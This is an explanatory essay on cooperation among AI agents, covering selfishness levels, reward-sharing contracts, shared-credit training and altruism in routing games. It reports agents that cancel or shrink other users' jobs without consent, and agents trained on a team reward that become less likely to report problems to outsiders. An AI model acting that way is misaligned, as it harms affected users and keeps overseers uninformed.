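At the clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if somebody moved a routine one. The agents often had the facts they needed but didn't act on them. When the facts arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had all of them in 57% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. Opus 5 agents mostly booked such patients for a later day instead of moving somebody else. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from any caller and book before ending the call raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Communication could also lower success. In the runs available for both setups, Opus 5 teams succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could exchange direct messages and 81% when they had only shared notes and the calendar.

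In the overnight budget and code queue tasks, both the agents' goals and their coordination caused problems. Someone's job had to wait, and an agent loyal to one user had little reason to delay that user's job. Teams merged the more valuable piece of code first in only 19–49% of pairs, while the single agent did so in 97–100%. Many agents also did nothing. As budget teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol.

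Runs in which agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent usually scored higher for the group than other runs of the same scenario. Agents using GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, while agents using Opus 5 never did. A user whose job was cancelled could fairly object, even if the budget went to something more valuable.

### Good outcomes from opposed goals

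Agents whose goals largely conflict can also do well together. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the correlation is −0.69, full cooperation is worth 2 to each player. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood's measure of collective capability doesn't depend on how a group cooperates, but they mention commitments, communication, norms and institutions as possible ways to do so. None of these can raise the total payoff in a constant-sum game.

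One method is an agreement. Suppose each prisoner can sign a contract to cooperate, which binds them only if both sign, and that both will defect otherwise. A prisoner who signs gets 3 if the other signs and 1 if not, while a prisoner who refuses gets 1 either way. Neither can lose by signing, and they don't have to like or trust each other, but they do have to trust whoever enforces the contract.

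Repetition can do the same without an enforcer. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. The first to defect gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, but 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so one later round cancels the gain. If the chance of another round is always p, a player can expect p/(1 − p) later rounds. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile when p is at least 50%. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, so the players now have the hunters' problem of settling on the better equilibrium. Repetition can't explain the high claims in the experiments by Capra and colleagues, because participants changed partners at random.

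A prisoner's dilemma with a contract or future rounds is arguably no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood accept that an analyst can treat such arrangements as part of the game, so that better cooperators face easier games, but they still measure the ability to cooperate separately from preferences. The contract doesn't change how either prisoner ranks the four original outcomes. Other remedies work by changing the payoffs.

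Experiments by Paliskara and colleagues suggest that shared priorities and a leader can help agents coordinate when their users compete. In the code queue, they gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader who announced which change would have to wait. Teams then achieved 97% of the best possible value, more than the single agent, although there were only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the order of priority and no leader, so the order seems to have mattered more than the leader. With the overnight budget, teams whose leader ranked jobs by value also beat the single agent when there were four or eight users, but the largest teams did not. Paliskara and colleagues warn that when people's agents happen to meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody to appoint a leader or set priorities.

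## How much agents must care about each other's payoffs

A contract or the prospect of further rounds can lead two prisoners to cooperate even if each cares only about their own payoff. Giving each a stake in the other's success can also lead them to cooperate. If both cared only about their total payoff, they would always cooperate, because cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. A smaller stake is also enough, and the smallest that is enough measures how far each prisoner's interest is from the group's.

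### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma that outcome is mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3 and the total is 6. A player who defects alone gets 5, and the total falls to 5. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if

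3 + 6α ≥ 5 + 5α

so α has to be at least 2.

Dividing the defector's gain of 2 by the group's loss of 1 gives the same answer. If only one outcome has the highest total, the selfishness level is the largest such ratio among the moves by which a player gains from leaving that outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, the only claim that earns more than 100 against a claim of 100 is 99. It earns the traveller 1 more and lowers the total from 200 to 198, so the level is 1/2. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by leaving the joint hunt, so the level is 0.

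| Game | Gain from the tempting move | Loss to the group | Selfishness level | Weight on the other's payoff, if one's own counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Stag hunt | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows because the total includes the player's own payoff. At α = 2, a prisoner counts their own payoff three times and the other's twice.

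Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is unrelated to how much the players lose in equilibrium. The traveller's dilemma, for example, has a much higher price of anarchy than the prisoner's dilemma (50 against 3), but its players need a smaller stake in the total payoff for the best outcome to be an equilibrium. Unlike the price of anarchy, the selfishness level doesn't depend on where zero is set on the payoff scale, but it does require all payoffs to be in common units.

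### What the level leaves out

A selfishness level of 0 doesn't rule out failure. In the stag hunt, both hunting hare remains an equilibrium however much the hunters care about the total, because a hunter who switches to stag alone drops from 3 to 0 and the total drops from 6 to 3. Caring about the total does make hunting stag less risky. At α = 1, a hunter should hunt stag if the chance that the other will too is above 50%, compared with 75% when hunters care only about their own payoffs.

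The travellers face a similar problem once they care enough about each other's payoffs. At α = 1/2, neither gains by undercutting the other, so every pair of equal claims from 2 to 100 is an equilibrium. There are now 99 equilibria, including the original game's only one at 2, and the travellers still have to agree on a claim.

Too little concern can also produce a lopsided result. If α is between 1/3 and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, one player defects and the other cooperates in the stable outcomes. The total payoff rises from 2 to 5, but the cooperator gets 0.

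The level can be 0 even when the players' interests are completely opposed. In the game where two players can take a coin from each other, every outcome has the same total payoff, so the equilibrium has the highest possible total and the level is 0.

Some games have an infinite level. Suppose two farmers share a pasture, and each farmer's payoff is the fraction of it they use multiplied by the fraction left unused. Their total payoff is highest when they use half the pasture between them. If each uses 0.25 and one goes up to 0.26, that farmer gains 0.0024 while the total falls by 0.0001, so the gain is 24 times the loss. If the farmer goes up to only 0.251, the gain is 249 times the loss. This ratio grows without limit as the increase shrinks, so no finite α makes the best outcome stable.

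Apt and Schäfer correctly conclude that concern for the total cannot lead the players to a social optimum in this game, but it still brings them much closer to one. The farmers reach 89% of the highest total with α = 0 and 98% with α = 1. An analyst who finds an infinite level should therefore check how close a moderate stake comes to the highest total.

### Signing over part of the reward

Adding a share of the total to everyone's payoff requires a source of extra reward. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use the players' own payoffs. Before the game, each player signs a contract to keep a proportion s of their payoff and divide the rest equally among the others.

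Suppose each prisoner keeps a share s of their own payoff and signs over the rest to the other. If the other cooperates, a cooperator gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3, and a defector gets 5s. If the other defects, a cooperator gets 5(1 − s), and a defector gets 1. Cooperation is better in the first case if s is below 3/5 and in the second if s is below 4/5, so each prisoner has to sign over at least 2/5. This agrees with the selfishness level, since keeping 3/5 of one's own payoff and receiving 2/5 of the other's weights the two payoffs at 3 to 2.

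The contract must meet a stricter standard than the selfishness level. Willis and colleagues count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. This avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, but some games cannot be resolved this way. In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches to stag alone lowers the total, so sharing payoffs cannot make the switch worthwhile. Willis and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of a social dilemma. In their own version of the stag hunt, two hare hunters get only 1 each, and cooperating is still the best choice when players keep up to 2/3 of their own payoffs.

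In larger groups, it matters who benefits from whose cooperation. Suppose defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating instead produces 3 for others. If the 3 is divided equally among all the other players, the largest proportion each can keep is

3 / (3 + n − 1)

That is 75% for two players, 60% for three, 25% for ten and 3% for a hundred. Each player gets only a small part of the benefit from any one player's cooperation, so each has little to offer in return.

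When the players form a ring and each one's cooperation helps only the next, the formula for equal sharing is the same. But if each player gives a share only to the person whose cooperation helps them, everyone can keep 75% of their payoff, however large the ring. A cooperator then gets back a quarter of the 3 they produce, or 0.75, which equals the three quarters of 1 that a defector keeps. Willis and colleagues also tried a group in which influence halves with each step around the circle. The proportion each player can keep then falls towards 3/7, or 43%, as the group grows. Directing the shares doesn't help when one central player deals separately with everybody else, because the central player has to reward each of the others.

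Equal contracts can't solve every coordination problem either. In a three-player game that Willis and colleagues call "Too Many Cooks in Prison", the total payoff is highest when exactly two players cooperate. An equal contract treats all players alike, so it can't determine which one should defect. An unequal contract can, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its own payoff.

The method also assumes that the players can make binding agreements and that they value the currency equally. Even then, a player may refuse to sign. In Chicken, a player who expects the other to give way can get 4 by standing firm but only 3 under the contract.

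### Designing each agent's goal

A designer who builds the agents can choose their goals. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to do this for large groups of learning programs. Their rule is that when one agent changes its behaviour and the others do not, its private utility and the group's utility must rise or fall together. They call private utilities that meet this condition "factored".

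The prisoners' payoffs break the rule, because defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the total by 1. *Theory of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert, 2003) explains that if the rule holds, the Nash equilibria are exactly the outcomes where no agent can raise the total by changing only its own action. Two agents might still raise it by changing together, as when both hunters are hunting hare and could switch to stag.

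The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to give every agent the group's utility. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* argues that this is often a poor choice, because an agent also needs to detect its own influence on its reward. Suppose 100 agents each contribute 0 or 1 to a total, choosing at random while they learn, and all receive the total as their reward. One agent's choice changes the reward by 1, but the other 99 choices make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5. The agent would need to try each option roughly 200 times to distinguish the effect of its own choice from this variation.

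Wolpert and Tumer's solution is the "wonderful life utility":

the group's utility − what the group's utility would be if the agent's action were fixed at a default

If the default is to contribute nothing, each agent's reward in this example is its own contribution, and one trial of each option is enough. The rule still holds, because the agent can't affect the term the formula subtracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, with defection as the default, a cooperator gets 6 − 5 = 1 against a cooperator and 5 − 2 = 3 against a defector, while a defector always gets 0.

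Wolpert reports that such utilities have produced group results up to orders of magnitude better than those from shared utilities. They can't always remove the noise completely. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states that, in general, private utilities can't both satisfy the rule and depend only on each agent's own move. The designer must also estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which is easy when the outcome is a sum and hard when it comes from a negotiation.

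### Shared rewards in practice

Experiments with learning agents support both the need for agents to have a stake in each other's payoffs and the worry about noise. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven agents to pick apples that regrow only if some remain nearby. When each agent kept its whole reward, they stripped the trees. The researchers then made the agents share increasing portions of their rewards. The group collected 295 apples on average when each agent kept 33% of its reward, and 540 when each kept 29%.

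In a second game, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a river, and the best result came when each agent kept 25% of its own reward. One agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got all its reward from the others' harvest. An equal split, in which each agent keeps a seventh, did no better. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions produced that reward. However, they used only five training runs per setting, and their tests found no clear difference between the best setting and those with slightly more sharing.

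Who receives the credit can matter even if the total doesn't change. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking game in which only one of two chefs can supply the ingredients. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit for intermediate steps. When the same credit went only to the chef who took each step, the supplier largely stopped supplying and the team's return fell to 0.4, compared with 168 for the best reward under shared credit and longer training.

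A large recent experiment shows that agents can learn fast enough from a shared reward for it to be useful. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents, in which a chief executive hires specialists. Every agent received the same credit for the team's result, with no estimate of what each had contributed. The average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The agents also learned to review one another's work more often and to set up team leaders.

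This is good evidence against a general rule that agents need individual credit. But unlike Wolpert and Tumer's agents, the members of each team all used the same model, so anything one member learned, the others learned too. Zarov and colleagues also trained on large batches, which average out some of the noise.

With the shared reward, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report problems to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues suspect that this happened because training never rewarded such reports, although they did not test that explanation. Sharing a reward with its team gives an agent no reason to care about anyone the reward leaves out.

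### When concern for others makes things worse

So far, more concern has at worst left a bad equilibrium in place. It can also create one. Suppose Ana and Ben drive to work every morning, and the North Road and the South Road each take 10 minutes per car using them. Ana's direct route is the South Road and Ben's is the North Road. Each can also take the other road, which adds a detour of 15 minutes. Their travel times are:

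| | Ben goes direct | Ben takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana goes direct** | 10, 10 | 20, 35 |
| **Ana takes the detour** | 35, 20 | 25, 25 |

If Ana and Ben each care only about their own time, going direct is better whatever the other does, and each arrives in 10 minutes. Now suppose both care only about their total time, and both are taking the detour. If Ana alone switched to the direct route, she would save 5 minutes but delay Ben by 10, because she would join him on the South Road. Ben faces the same choice, so neither switches, and each morning their trips take 50 minutes in total instead of the 20 they would take if both went direct. If Ana cared only about her own time, she would switch, and Ben would then have a reason to switch too.

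In this example, the worse equilibrium appears once each driver gives the other's time at least half the weight of their own. The direct routes also remain an equilibrium, so the drivers are worse off only if they start at the worse one.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found how bad such equilibria can get when delays rise in a straight line with traffic. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, state the result as a limit on the price of anarchy:

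(5 + 4w) / (2 + w)

Here w is 0 for players who care only about their own delay and 1 for players who care only about the total. As w rises from 0 to 1, the limit rises from 2.5 to 3, so the worst equilibrium in the worst such game gets worse as players care more about the total. As with Ana and Ben, this happens because a change of route can affect many people, and an altruist will put up with a bad route to spare them.

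The bound for the best equilibrium, by contrast, improves as concern grows. Chen and colleagues show that its total delay is at most 2/(1 + w) times the lowest possible, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as w rises from 0 to 1. Concern therefore makes a good outcome easier to sustain, though it may also sustain worse ones. In some simpler games, concern improves even the worst equilibrium. If every player picks one machine from the same set, delays again rise linearly, and nobody randomises, the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1 as concern grows.

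Altruists can also cause harm when they share roads with selfish drivers. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considers a mix of altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and selfish commuters. The worst-case harm is greatest when altruists make up exactly half the traffic, and it disappears as their share approaches none or all. These are limits over whole classes of road networks, so they don't show how often the harm occurs.

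### Telling language models to care

People who use language models usually can't change the rewards the models trained on, but they can tell a model how much to care about others. Several experiments express this as an angle called social value orientation. At 0°, an agent cares only about its own payoff, and at 45° it cares equally about its own payoff and the average payoff of the others. The tangent of the angle is the weight the agent gives the others' average payoff relative to its own, so the required stake corresponds to about 34° in the prisoner's dilemma and about 18° in the traveller's dilemma.

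Instructions to be selfish or prosocial have had mixed effects. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), models played a game in which stopping early is individually rational but leaves the players with less. At every step, models with more prosocial instructions were less likely to stop. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), models played a game about a shared settlement on Mars. Those with selfish instructions rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered, but the instructions had a limited effect on the group's results, perhaps because the models already tended to help.

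Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, varied how much a model gained from the team's success. A model could uncover a hidden danger for its partner by giving up a reward of 0.35 and paying a fee. The team's success was worth 1, so with a fee of 0.10, the model gained from helping only if its share was above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra all started helping in most cases at close to the predicted share. Across nine fees, each model's average error from the prediction was 0.03 or less.

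When helping lowered its own payoff, Fable 5 still helped in 98% of decisions and Opus 4.8 in 46%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. This generosity did not carry over to a version in which models played both parts, where Fable 5 uncovered the danger in only 6% of cases at a fee of 0.15, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much a model appears to care in one setting is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in another.

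Concern for others' payoffs may also fail to last if selfish agents do better. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three language models to write strategies for social dilemmas, some with a selfish disposition and some with a collective one. They then let agents copy the strategies that earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with low payoffs. An agent that cares about others' payoffs only because of an instruction stops caring when somebody replaces that instruction. A contract that shares rewards avoids relying on the instruction because it changes which strategies earn the most.
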